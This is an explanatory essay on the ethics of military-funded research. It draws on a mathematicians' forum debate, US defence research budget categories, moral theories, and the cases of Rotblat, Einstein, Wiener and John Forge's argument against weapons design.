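# Should researchers take part in military-funded research? Outcomes, rules and the realist appeal to order

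## What military-funded research is, and three ways of judging it

Military-funded research is research that a defence ministry, an armed service or one of their agencies pays for, whether or not the goal is a weapon. It includes missile engineering as well as pure mathematics done on an air force grant. The Online Ethics Center's *Military & Defense Research Subject Aid* recounts how the Second World War and the atomic bomb made many scientists and engineers newly conscious of their role in war. They have argued ever since about whether to take part.

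### A dispute among mathematicians

One such argument took place in February 2021 on an online forum for category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Jade Master (2021), in *The Responsibility of the Scientist Today*, posted passages from an essay by the mathematician Alexandre Grothendieck and asked colleagues where they stood. About twenty replied within two days, and most of what they wrote fits one of three answers.

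Grothendieck held that scientists must not contribute to killing. He considered accepting an army contract, or even organising a seminar that the army partly funds, to be collaboration, and he thought no discovery, however useful, could justify it. Master shared his values but asked only that people move away from military money in future decisions whenever they can.

Others judged military funding by its results. Martti Karvonen would have preferred a smaller army and more direct funding of science, but mathematicians do not set the army's budget. Given that budget, Karvonen thought the money was better spent on category theory, with no conditions attached, than on whatever the army would otherwise buy. Another participant replied that an army that can point to successful research may get a bigger budget the next year. Karvonen welcomed this as the right sort of objection, and came to think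 it was hard to estimate whether scientists who take the money shrink the rest of the army's budget, enlarge it or leave it unchanged. Joshua Meyers applied the same test to refusing the money. Even if the military does harm and refusal is a tactic against that harm, Meyers argued, it does not follow that anyone should refuse, because the tactic may fail or have bad side effects.

Ben Sprott gave the remaining answer, which is to support the power that keeps order. Sprott argued that researchers who take US military money are in effect supporting American global power, and that scientists have no justification for withdrawing because life under that power has long been good for many people. Another participant asked whether a Chinese or European researcher could then take military money to balance the Americans, and thought this made no moral sense.

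A forum thread is poor evidence of what mathematicians in general believe, and several of these people had lived on military grants. The thread is still a useful illustration because people in it mix the different answers together, as they do in ordinary talk. Grothendieck himself argued from a rule, but he also predicted that military funding of science would raise the military's share of national revenue and lend the army "an aura of innocence". Those predictions are about results, and his rule could still hold even if they turned out to be false.

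### Four ways of taking part

Some of the disagreement came from people having different acts in mind.

The most direct form of military-funded research is designing a weapon. The philosopher John Forge defines weapons research as research that aims to design a new or improved weapon, or the systems needed to use one. Researchers who do this work know what the product is for.

In applied work under a defence contract, the client sets the problem, and the product may be anything from a targeting system to a better bandage. John Baez, a mathematical physicist who had been a subcontractor for DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for ambitious new technology), said that a subcontractor gets "bossed around more" than the holder of a grant.

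Researchers who do basic research on a defence grant propose their own questions. Bob Coecke, then at Oxford, described a phone call from the US Air Force's research office asking whether he could use a million dollars, with the proposal due the next day. He chose the subject, the logic of how the meanings of words combine, and proposed it with a colleague. Nobody asked him for a weapon. However, few grants are this easy to get, and Baez pointed out that applicants for any grant must at least promise to work on something fashionable.

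Last, a military may use a scientist's open work even if the scientist took no military money and perhaps never learns of the use. Steve Huntsman, who did defence work enthusiastically, told the forum's participants that he read their papers and that they should stop publishing if they did not want people like him to get ideas. One participant who believed in both open science and refusing to collaborate admitted that the two ideals conflict.

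An argument that applies to one of these acts may not apply to another. Refusing a grant does not keep a theorem from the army if the theorem will appear in an open journal whoever pays for it. Master therefore objected to two other effects of defence grants. The grants often bring in mathematicians who work for the Department of Defense or its contractors, and these people learn the speciality and use it in their other projects. The grants also earn the department goodwill. The reply was that the first effect is a reason to avoid working with military employees, not a reason to refuse a grant that involves no such contact. That seems right, but it does not answer the point about goodwill. By contrast, a weapons designer usually cannot argue that the results would have been public anyway, because the drawings are usually secret.

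### How the Pentagon sorts research, and what it pays

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, divides its spending on research, development, test and evaluation into eight numbered categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the department calls the first three, 6.1 to 6.3, its science and technology budget, which funds the knowledge needed for future military systems. Most of the later categories fund work that applies existing knowledge to current or near-term military needs. The amounts below, in billions of dollars, come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

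| Category | What it covers | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Study of fundamental phenomena, with no specific product in mind | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 6.2 Applied research | Attempts to exploit discoveries, for instance in new materials or devices | 6.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Demonstrations that a technology works and has a military use | 9.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
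| All research, development, test and evaluation | The eight categories, plus a separate fund for missile defence | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |

The years are fiscal years, which begin in October. The separate fund in the bottom row is for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, and holds $21.1 billion in 2026 and $17.5 billion in the 2027 request. The 2026 total includes $65.5 billion from a special 2025 spending law. The last column shows only the president's request, as the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the last of its own funding bills for 2027 until 16 November.

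The official definitions separate the categories less sharply than the numbering suggests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (2004) defines basic research as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". *RDTE Budget Activities* adds that the fields of study are those "related to long-term national security needs". So the funder has chosen the field with later use in mind, even if the researcher has no application in view. Applied research, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), "may not be fully distinguishable" from the basic research it grows out of. The *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (2008) requires 6.3 work to be directly relevant to identified military needs, though the work should end in proof of feasibility rather than in hardware for the troops.

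These categories describe how far the work is from a finished product, but they are a bad guide to what the product does. In 2026 the Army's applied research included $176 million for "Lethality Technology" and $187 million for "Medical Technology". Its 6.3 budget included $340 million for long-range precision fires (missiles and artillery) and $36 million for humanitarian demining. Even 6.1 included $95 million for basic research on electronic warfare. A scientist who knows only that a grant is 6.1 money can infer that any weapon is probably a long way off, but not much about what the research is for.

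Dual-use knowledge or technology, which has both civilian and military uses, makes the sorting harder still. Software that mathematicians have proved free of certain errors can run a medical device or a drone. In 2017 the Army's research office announced that it saw military applications for homotopy type theory, an abstract approach to the foundations of mathematics, so a mathematician who thinks military money is harmless because the work has no use may be wrong that it has no use. Defensive research is also hard to sort. The Online Ethics Center points out that others may adopt research on protection against chemical or biological attack for offensive ends, or that it may lower the barriers to using such weapons.

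Categories 6.1 to 6.3 made up about 13% of the 2026 total, and basic research alone about 1%. A third of the money, $69 billion, went to category 6.7, which mostly means upgrading systems that the forces already have or are about to buy. Government statisticians do not count that as research and development. By their narrower definition, only $89 billion of a preliminary $141 billion for 2025 qualified, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*. The department is still the largest federal funder of research and development, with half the federal total in 2024 by the Congressional Research Service's count. The whole national defence budget for 2026 was about $1 trillion, Michael O'Hanlon said in July at Brookings' *The FY 2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

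Universities receive a small part of this money, and it is spread very unevenly across fields. In 2024 they spent $64.6 billion of federal research money, of which $10.2 billion, or 16%, came from the Department of Defense, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. (A separate survey by the center, *In FY 2024, Federal Science and Engineering Support for Higher Education Declined*, counts what agencies committed to universities for science and engineering that year, and puts the department's share at $5.1 billion, or 11%.) By the spending measure, the department supplied 44% of federal money for university computer science, more than the National Science Foundation did. Its share was 28% in mathematics and statistics, 67% in aerospace engineering, 5% in the life sciences and 4% in astronomy. A researcher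 who resolves never to take military money therefore gives up the main federal source in aerospace engineering but very little in astronomy.

American figures dominate this debate partly because American researchers are so open about who funds them, as one participant in Master's thread complained. Other governments fund military research too. The European Union has begun to do so, and Britain now courts whole universities through its Defence Universities Alliance.

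### The theories behind the answers

Philosophers have names for the kinds of reasoning that the mathematicians were using.

Consequentialism is the view that acts, or rules, are right or wrong according to the value of their outcomes. A consequentialist physicist offered an air force grant compares what will probably happen if they accept with what will probably happen if they decline, counting the effects on everyone. Which choice is right depends on the facts. Karvonen's doubt about army budgets concerns those facts, and a consequentialist who thought that grants increase army budgets could agree with Grothendieck.

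Deontology is the view that duties require some acts and forbid others, and that better outcomes do not automatically override those duties. A duty can lead someone into defence work, though people tend to associate deontology with refusal. An immunologist might join an army vaccine programme because they believe they owe protection to the soldiers who protect them, even if another job would save somewhat more lives.

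A constraint is a stricter kind of duty, which prohibits an act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. Suppose a firm asks an engineer to design a nerve-gas shell and promises to drop two other nerve-gas designs in return. An engineer who accepts a constraint against designing such weapons refuses, even though this results in two designs instead of one. Grothendieck's claim that no discovery can justify collaboration resembles such a constraint.

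Just war theory is a set of principles for when war may be fought (just cause) and how (just means). The philosopher Aaron Fichtelberg applied both parts to arms engineers in a 2006 paper that the Online Ethics Center summarises. He argues that engineers are responsible for their choice of employer, including its customers, and for the types of arms they develop. Since the theory allows some wars and some weapons, some defence jobs can be permissible under it and others not.

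Political realists hold that states compete for power and security without a ruler above them, and that policy should be judged by prudence under that condition. They hope for order, meaning a stable distribution of power in which major war is rare and states can plan ahead. One way to pursue order is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Legislators appeal to deterrence when they fund research. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, partly to "deter our adversaries".

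The best-known example from research is the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, after the physicist Leo Szilard became convinced that Germany would try to build an atomic bomb. In it, Einstein told Roosevelt that such a bomb was conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and urged him to speed up American experiments. No authority above national governments could have stopped Germany, so it was prudent for the United States to find out whether the weapon would work.

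But that is advice to a government. Realism is a view about states, and it does not settle what a particular scientist should do. Einstein never worked on the bomb, and he later said that he would have done nothing for it had he known that the Germans would fail. A scientist who accepts that "this state needs military strength" needs a further premise to conclude that "I should help to supply it". That premise might be a duty, such as the duty of citizens to serve a state that protects them, or a claim about outcomes, that the order in question is good for people and that this piece of research adds to it. Sprott made the second kind of argument when he appealed to how well people had lived under American power, and both parts of that claim need evidence. A realist could accept that strength keeps the peace and still advise a physicist to turn down a particular project because the weapon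 would frighten a rival into arming faster.

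## The case from outcomes, for and against taking part

Claims about outcomes are easier to compare once someone writes them out as a sum. The usual tool is expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is. A researcher could write the expected value of joining a project, V, like this:

V = Σ pᵢ (Aᵢ − Hᵢ) + C − O

- **i** numbers the possible uses of the work. A missile might deter an invasion, help to repel one, or end up with a dictator who bought it. The sign Σ means that the researcher works out the expression for each use and adds up the results.
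- **pᵢ** is the probability of use i. Strictly, it is the amount by which joining raises that probability, since the project may go ahead with somebody else.
- **Aᵢ** is the harm that use i averts, such as the deaths in an invasion that never happens.
- **Hᵢ** is the harm that use i does, to soldiers as well as civilians and on every side.
- **C** is the expected benefit to civilian life, for instance from a new material that also improves artificial hips.
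- **O** is the opportunity cost, meaning the good that the same effort would have done elsewhere.

All the terms need a common unit, such as lives. If V is above zero, joining is better than the alternative.

In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Thomas Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to find out how a flu virus could spread through the air between people. He supposes a 50% chance that the knowledge leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance that it leads to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. The expected result is 2,500 lives saved and 5,000 lost, so by this calculation the scientist should not go ahead.

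The possible attack outweighs the vaccine even though it is ten times less likely. However, if its probability were 2% instead of 5%, the balance would change from 2,500 lives lost to 500 saved, and nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack that precisely. The formula is therefore more useful for finding which estimate people disagree about than for deciding what to do.

### Defence against aggression

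Conquest is the greatest harm that supporters of defence research hope to prevent. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 won many people over to this argument. In *No absolute unproblematic stance exists* (2024), an interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, a philosopher said that the war had "made a lot of people realise that they are not absolute pacifists". The philosopher also thought that a small military force would have been enough to prevent the genocide in Rwanda. If so, using that force would have prevented enormous harm while causing quite little.

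An essay at Classics of Strategy on Vannevar Bush, who helped to organise American research during the Second World War, calls the collaboration between scientists and the military essential to the Allied victory. The physicist Robert Adair (2001), in *Defending one's country is moral too*, replied to two colleagues that the men of his wartime platoon had contributed to the freedom those colleagues later used to choose their own paths. On this view, people who refuse defence work also benefit from it.

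These are strong cases, but they are wars in which most people now agree who the aggressor was. A weapons designer has to decide whether to take part years earlier, without knowing which war the weapon will be used in. The US Army began to field the Javelin anti-tank missile in 1996. American troops fired it during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Ukrainians fired it at Russian tanks in 2022. An estimate of the good and harm done by an engineer who joined the Javelin project has to include both wars.

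### More accurate weapons and the number of strikes

Supporters also hope to make weapons more discriminate, so that attacks kill fewer bystanders. In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, the science writer John Horgan describes the argument that armed drone crews, who often work from bases in the United States, should be less prone to the panic and fury that lead soldiers to kill the wrong people. He also quotes the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, who thought that neuroscience might lead to methods "morally superior to other tactics", such as incapacitating people with chemicals instead of killing them with bombs.

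But the number of civilians a weapon kills also depends on how often people use it. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year that kill two civilians each on average, or 200 a year. Engineers then improve the guidance so that each strike kills only one on average, which would save 100 lives a year if nothing else changed. But commanders now approve attacks near houses, which they would once have ruled out, so the number of strikes triples to 300 a year and civilian deaths rise to 300.

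Suppose engineers make a weapon more accurate, cutting civilian deaths per strike from two to one. Total civilian deaths from the strikes then fall only if the number of strikes less than doubles. If it triples from 100 to 300, the strikes kill 100 more civilians than before. The increase might still be worth it if the extra strikes save more than 100 civilians, for example by destroying rocket launchers aimed at a city. Officers and politicians, not the engineers, decide how many strikes to carry out.

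The evidence that precision has led to more force is suggestive but thin. Horgan reports that the US military had deployed more than 7,000 drones and that drone attacks had killed many civilians in Afghanistan and Pakistan. He cites a report by Stanford and New York University scholars, which concluded that the strikes in Pakistan had helped armed groups recruit and had motivated further attacks. If that is right, even an accurate strike can do harm that a count of its victims leaves out. Horgan also repeats an army chaplain's fear that soldiers who see the enemy only as "blips on a screen" will lose the horror that deters people from war. But the chaplain was worried about distance, and drones offer both distance and precision, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

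Journalists recorded one American drone strike in Pakistan in 2004, more than a hundred in 2010 and three in 2016. The rise fits the worry that accurate weapons lead to more strikes, because the United States was not fighting a ground war in Pakistan and would probably not have sent troops or bombers across the border so often. By 2016 drones were no less accurate than in 2010, but the White House had tightened its rules and the war in neighbouring Afghanistan had shrunk. Accurate weapons seem to make frequent strikes politically possible without making them inevitable. The counts don't show how many strikes a less accurate air force would have carried out, or whether a deadlier ground offensive would have replaced the drone strikes.

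### Better-informed commanders

Some researchers hope to improve the decisions of the people who use force. In *Why I took military funding* (2016), the AI researcher Joanna Bryson describes how she came to accept money from the US Air Force's research office. Growing up during the Vietnam War had left her with what she calls a "gut-level pacifist purism". In March 2008 the funders approached her about a programme on cultural variation. The funding was also meant to improve agent-based modelling in the social sciences, in which researchers simulate many individuals on a computer and observe how they behave together. Bryson thought that anyone who objected to such research merely because the military paid for it should not be using the internet.

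That argument seemed sound to Bryson, but it was the thought of Iraq and Afghanistan that overcame her reluctance. Between 2001 and 2004, the US military made mistakes there that led to the deaths of many Afghans and Iraqis and some Americans, and by 2008 it openly admitted these mistakes. Bryson believed that planners who better understood how behaviour varies between cultures might have avoided some of these deaths.

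Bryson talked the decision over with many people, including a woman who was appalled that she could consider work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson answered that she might be affecting that already, because she put all her code online for anyone to use. The woman shouted that this was why she herself studied the evolution of language, which could not be used for anything good or bad. But the core of Bryson's proposal to the Air Force was her own research on the evolution of language, in particular on how sharing information altruistically could be adaptive. This is why she calls basic research a myth, meaning that no research is safely remote from any use.

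Bryson turned down some military money. When she was finishing her doctorate, the United States was funding only battlefield robotics in her part of the field. She took a job in England, largely because she doubted that reducing human involvement in warfare made the world safer. The funder was the same in both cases, and she chose based on what she expected the work to do.

Bryson's case depends on planners using the knowledge to avoid mistakes. They could also use it to pick targets, or to feel confident about an invasion they would otherwise have thought too risky. She does not point to any decision her research improved. She also grants that a destabilised world gives money to arms merchants, who destabilise it further, and that universities are partly involved. Her account shows that a thoughtful person can expect taking part to do good, but it is not evidence that it did.

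Ketra Schmitt of Concordia University makes a broader version of the argument in *Ethical Defense Research?* (2025), an editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, which Schmitt edits. Schmitt has assessed terrorism risks and heard colleagues express misgivings about that work. The editorial puts world military spending at about $2.4 trillion a year and notes that Ukraine spends the largest share of its national income on defence. Schmitt argues that people need security and that someone has to make sure governments spend this money well. Arms companies may profit from conflict, but Schmitt thinks this makes it more urgent for researchers trained in ethics to get involved. The editorial asks "Who is left in the room?" if they all stay away because defence is messy.

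Schmitt's best example is the engineer's duty to inform. In the same issue of the magazine, C. L. Tracy examined American work on hypersonic missiles and argued that engineers can lend credibility to exaggerated claims, which politicians and contractors then repeat. An engineer who gives an honest estimate of what a missile can do may keep a government from buying a useless weapon or frightening a rival with one.

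This is mainly an argument for paying attention to defence, and Schmitt says that taking the money is "more fraught". Researchers can study weapons policy without a military grant. Schmitt also admits that hoping to steer defence agencies towards better behaviour is optimistic and perhaps naive. Critics who join an institution to change it should allow for some chance that it will change their own views. An essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gradually turns its researchers into consequentialists with deep confidence in deterrence. The ethics of the work go largely undiscussed there, while the pay is good and the scientific freedom considerable. The foundation campaigns against nuclear weapons, so it is not a neutral observer, but the process the essay describes is plausible.

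### Spin-offs

Military research has also produced technology that civilians value. Schmitt lists radio-frequency tags, lasers, robotics, GPS, and ARPAnet, the computer network that grew into the internet. Horgan adds advances in health care and transport. His favourite example is DARPA's 1968 grant to the political scientist Gene Sharp, who used it to research and write his first book on non-violent resistance. Sharp's writings have reportedly inspired movements that brought down governments in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine, Tunisia and Egypt.

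Spin-offs count in favour of joining only to the extent that they exceed what the same money and people would have achieved in civilian research. In the formula, spin-offs raise C, but O includes those civilian achievements.

Civilian funders would probably have produced similar computer networks, though perhaps later. In the 1960s Donald Davies, at Britain's civilian National Physical Laboratory, independently worked out packet switching, the method ARPAnet used of cutting messages into small blocks. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory that does no military work. GPS is stronger evidence for military funding. It needed a fleet of satellites that cost billions of dollars before anyone could use it, and no civilian agency was offering to pay for one in the 1970s. Europe later built a similar system, Galileo, under civilian control, but by then GPS had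 shown how useful satellite navigation was.

The military may have an advantage where a technology needs a single rich customer who will wait many years for results. But any such advantage would come from scale and patience, and a civilian agency with the same budget could have both. Researchers have done surprisingly little to test this. Schmitt points to two efforts from the 1960s: the Pentagon's Project Hindsight, which traced the origins of innovations in missile systems, and a National Science Foundation project it inspired, which studied five civilian inventions. Schmitt was shocked by how little later scholars had built on them. However, even a perfect history of an invention's origins cannot show what a different funder would have achieved with the same money.

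The argument is stronger for one person with a grant offer than for a country setting its budget. A parliament can move a billion dollars from the army to a science foundation, but a mathematician who declines an army grant usually cannot redirect the money, and the army may spend it on something worse, as Karvonen pointed out in the debate among category theorists. For that mathematician, O covers only their own time and any other funding they could find. Either way, spin-offs are a weak reason to join a project to build a weapon, because most of the effort goes into making the weapon work.

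### Arms races, spread and cost

Opponents can use the same formula with different numbers. Horgan asks his engineering students whether their work will make the world safer or more dangerous, and whether it might provoke a conflict by setting off an arms race. If a rival matches each new weapon, neither side becomes safer, so the work averts almost no harm. Any war is then deadlier, and both sides have spent money they could have used elsewhere.

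Physics Today's *Physicists need to be talking about nuclear weapons* raises a subtler form of this worry about the programme that maintains American warheads without test explosions. The programme's laser experiments may help other countries learn the science of thermonuclear weapons. A better understanding of weapons physics could also lead designers to propose changes that someone would then want to test. The article accepts that nuclear weapons deter the spread of local wars such as the one in Ukraine, but doubts that they alone explain why the great powers have not fought each other since 1945.

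Weapon designs also spread to new users and stay in use for decades. The philosopher John Forge uses the assault rifle as an example. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 in the 1940s to defend the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union no longer exists, but factories in many countries have made tens of millions of these rifles and their copies, and armies, militias and child soldiers have carried them in wars that had nothing to do with Soviet defence. A designer tends to count the harm averted in the war that worries them at the time, while the harm done builds up over decades among people the designer could not have identified. Invaded peoples have also defended themselves with Kalashnikovs, so this does not show that every design does more harm than good, but an estimate that covers only the first customer leaves out most of the uses.

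Opportunity cost is perhaps the most certain objection, since researchers give up years of other work whether or not a war comes. James Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, an article for an American Trotskyist newspaper, complained that Hitler had set some of the best brains in Europe to work on rocket planes, poison gas and ribbon parachutes. Schmitt takes the figure of $2.4 trillion as a reason for researchers to help spend the money well, but an opponent would ask how much of it could have gone to medicine. More is lost when the researcher who joins is an immunologist who could work on malaria than when it is a rocket engine specialist who would otherwise make fireworks.

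### Koepsell's calculus

Most of these arguments concern ordinary harms. The philosopher David Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, considers research that could end in catastrophe, whoever pays for it. One of his imagined scientists wakes with an idea for doubling the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The idea has no peaceful use, and others will probably have it too, perhaps within five years. Koepsell argues that such scientists can have a duty to refrain. They may think about the idea, but they should at least not spread it. He wants scientists to accept this duty personally rather than have a regulator police their thoughts. He also suggests governments could make some ethical training a condition of grants.

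Koepsell derives the duty partly from the rules for medical experiments on people, which require researchers to respect their subjects, aim at some benefit and treat vulnerable groups justly. He asks scientists to treat all of humanity as the subject of dangerous research. To decide when the duty applies, he offers a "crude utilitarian calculus". A scientist may proceed if L + P is greater than R, where L is the likelihood that others will independently discover and use the dangerous thing, P is the potential benefit of investigating it now, and R is the risk.

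He tries it on two cases. Ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and freezes any other water it touches. Koepsell sets R at 100, L at 99 and P at 0, since there would be no remedy for a frozen ocean. L and P total 99, just short of R, so nobody should investigate ice-nine. For smallpox, he sets R at 90. He sets L at 70 because Russian stocks may already have reached other hands, and P at 10 because good vaccines already exist. The total of 80 is less than 90, so nobody should investigate smallpox either.

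The calculus is seriously flawed because it adds a likelihood to a benefit, which are different kinds of quantity, and so can permit research that helps nobody. If L were 95, P were 0 and R were 90, a scientist could go ahead merely because others were likely to make the discovery too. Koepsell clearly does not want this result, since he attacks what he calls the "eventual" fallacy, the idea that anyone may investigate anything now because someone will discover it eventually. Douglas avoids the problem by multiplying each benefit and harm by its probability.

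Koepsell's history of smallpox is more persuasive than his arithmetic. By 1977 an international campaign had wiped out the disease in nature, and only laboratory stocks remained. Some scientists argued for keeping these for research. The Soviet Union then turned the virus into a weapon, and fear of such weapons became the main reason for further research on smallpox. A scientist who considers only the next experiment may conclude that it is worth doing, because the danger is now real. But Koepsell argues that the danger would not exist if scientists had supported destroying the stocks.

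### Three decisions that turned on expected use

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one, and he thought that a bomb in Allied hands would deter Hitler from using his. Deterring Hitler was nearly all the good he expected from the work.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat describes how that reason disappeared. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this as a betrayal of an ally, thousands of whose soldiers were dying every day. The physicist Niels Bohr also told him that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for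 Britain on Christmas Eve. He spent the rest of his academic career on medical physics, which gives some idea of what he could have been doing instead of working at Los Alamos.

Other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and they stayed. Some told Rotblat that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Like him, they were judging by outcomes, but they gave weight to a different use of the bomb. Others stayed to see whether their calculations were right, or because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

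The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's departure was less simple than this. Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the project partly pushed him out. French scientists on the Allied project wanted to go home and see their old chief, a known Communist. This caused a row between Groves and the British, and it became convenient for the head of the British team to remove non-British members such as Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen. Both accounts can be true, since Rotblat may have wanted to leave and the head of the British team may have been glad to let him go.

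A researcher deciding whether to stay on a secret project may have to estimate its uses from what the people running it choose to reveal, and those people want the researcher to stay. British atomic scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). Groves was convinced of this by about the end of November 1944. His biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's post, says that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working.

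In 1954 Albert Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing his letter to Roosevelt had been the one great mistake of his life, though he added that the danger of a German bomb had been some justification. Consequentialists disagree about such cases. Some judge an act by its actual consequences, and they can call the letter a mistake if the bomb has done more harm than good. Others judge it by the consequences a person could foresee. A German bomb was a reasonable fear in August 1939, so on their view Einstein may have acted rightly and still had cause for regret.

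The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused at an earlier stage. During the war he had developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Afterwards, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not necessarily innocent. He thought guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and would do nothing to protect civilians at home. He admitted that the company could get the paper anyway, so his refusal was largely a protest, and said he would not publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

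Wiener objected to the missiles because he expected them to destroy cities. He had not objected to weapons as such, and an anti-aircraft gun protects a city by shooting down bombers on their way to it. His forecast was reasonable in 1947, when the best-known guided missile was the German V-2, which could hardly hit anything smaller than a city. But it was partly wrong, because engineers later made guided missiles accurate enough to hit a single vehicle, and Ukraine has used guided missiles to shoot down missiles aimed at its cities. He also thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. None of this makes his refusal unreasonable at the time, but a refusal that depends on a forecast loses its basis if the forecast fails. Schmitt respects Wiener's choice and notes that it damaged his career and reputation,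 but would have preferred people like him to stay.

### Uses that nobody can foresee

Fenwick admired Wiener's refusal but saw that nobody can tell in advance which data will be useful to the military. If scientists should hold back whatever may do harm, Fenwick asked, should they not hold back everything new? The problem is just as bad for someone who wants to take part, since they cannot list the good uses in advance either.

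Forge replies, in his own chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, that foresight is often possible even if it is never complete. Newton could not have known every application of gravitation, but a physicist in 1939 and 1940 could see that publishing all the data on uranium might speed up a German bomb. Looking ahead has also become easier, because funders often require applicants to list the possible applications of their work. Forge sees no reason why applicants could not list the undesirable ones too. This demand is modest and sensible, though applicants who need the money have a reason to keep the list short.

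Some consequentialists answer that unforeseeable uses are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and people can decide based on the uses they can foresee. That is plausible for a theorem in number theory that no army has asked for, but less so for military-funded research. If an army has chosen to pay for a field because of its long-term security needs, that is some evidence that later uses will more often be military, even when nobody can yet describe them. It doesn't show whether those uses will do more good than harm.

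Douglas gives different replies. A researcher can make the best estimates available and treat the result as an imperfect guide. People who refuse to put numbers on their guesses are still guessing, and their biases are harder to see. If people tend to underrate disasters, they can give the worst outcomes extra weight. A committee with scientific and security expertise could make the estimates instead, leaving individual scientists to follow a simple rule.

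The last of these replies relies on a distinction between what makes an act right and how people should decide what to do. A consequentialist can hold that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome and still advise people not to calculate it each time, because they would do it badly. Someone offered an interesting and well-paid job on a missile is poorly placed to judge the missile's effects on the world. Rotblat's colleagues had the same problem when they stayed to see whether the bomb would work. A researcher might do better to adopt a rule in advance, such as never designing weapons. But the rule is justified only by its results, so if engineers in an invaded country would save more lives by breaking it, a consequentialist has to let them.

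## The rule against providing the means to harm

John Forge also defends a rule against designing weapons, but he does not base the rule on its results. He holds that designing a weapon is wrong unless the designer can justify it, and that no designer can.

### The argument, step by step

Forge has stated his case in several ways since 2004. Put together, they amount to this:

1. A weapon is a means to harm.
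2. Harming people is wrong without a justification, and the only justification is that it prevents at least as much harm as it causes.
3. People who knowingly provide the means to harm share responsibility for it, and need the same justification.
4. No weapon is inherently defensive, so whether it prevents more harm than it causes depends on who uses it and when.
5. Designers cannot know who will use their designs or when, so they can have no assurance of just use.
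6. Designing weapons is therefore wrong.

The claim about the nature of weapons needs some care, because people can use a weapon for several purposes. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Jai Galliott and Forge (2021) both discuss Forge's classification of these purposes. An artefact's primary purpose is what its designer designs it to do. For an assault rifle, this is to kill or injure people by shooting them. A soldier who ends a fight by threatening to shoot uses the rifle for a derivative purpose, since the threat works only because the rifle can kill. Someone who puts a flower in the barrel to cheer up a barrack room uses it for a secondary purpose, which has nothing to do with the design. Deterrence is a derivative purpose, so an engineer who wants a missile only to deter people still has to design one that would kill them.

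*No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) defends the "means principle", which says that people who knowingly supply others with a way to do harm act wrongly if that harm has no justification. This is Forge's answer to weapons designers, who may reply that they harm nobody. He imagines a weapons researcher called J, who does experiments and calculations all day and doesn't hurt even a laboratory animal. Since J works in a weapons laboratory, she can hardly say she did not know what the product was for.

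Forge holds a designer responsible for providing a means to kill, but for particular killings only if she had reason to believe that people would use her weapon in that conflict. The German army's Mauser rifle went into production in 1898, after some 25 years of work, according to a summary of Forge's book *The Morality of Weapons Design and Development* (2018). From 1941 German killing squads used it to shoot at least a million people in the Soviet Union. Forge thinks that nobody could hold Paul Mauser responsible for these atrocities. He is less consistent about Mikhail Kalashnikov. In one reply to Galliott he treats it as absurd to hold Kalashnikov responsible for millions of deaths, and in the next he says that Kalashnikov is responsible, among others, for a use Kalashnikov could not have known about. The argument requires only the weaker claim that Kalashnikov is responsible for providing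 the means.

None of this assumes pacifism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* describes as the view that no plausible moral theory could license the horrors of war. Forge does not deny that people and states may defend themselves. He thinks Soviet factories were clearly right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion. He also sees that pacifism would be a poor starting point for his case, because a pacifist who believed that deterrence prevents war might welcome weapons research.

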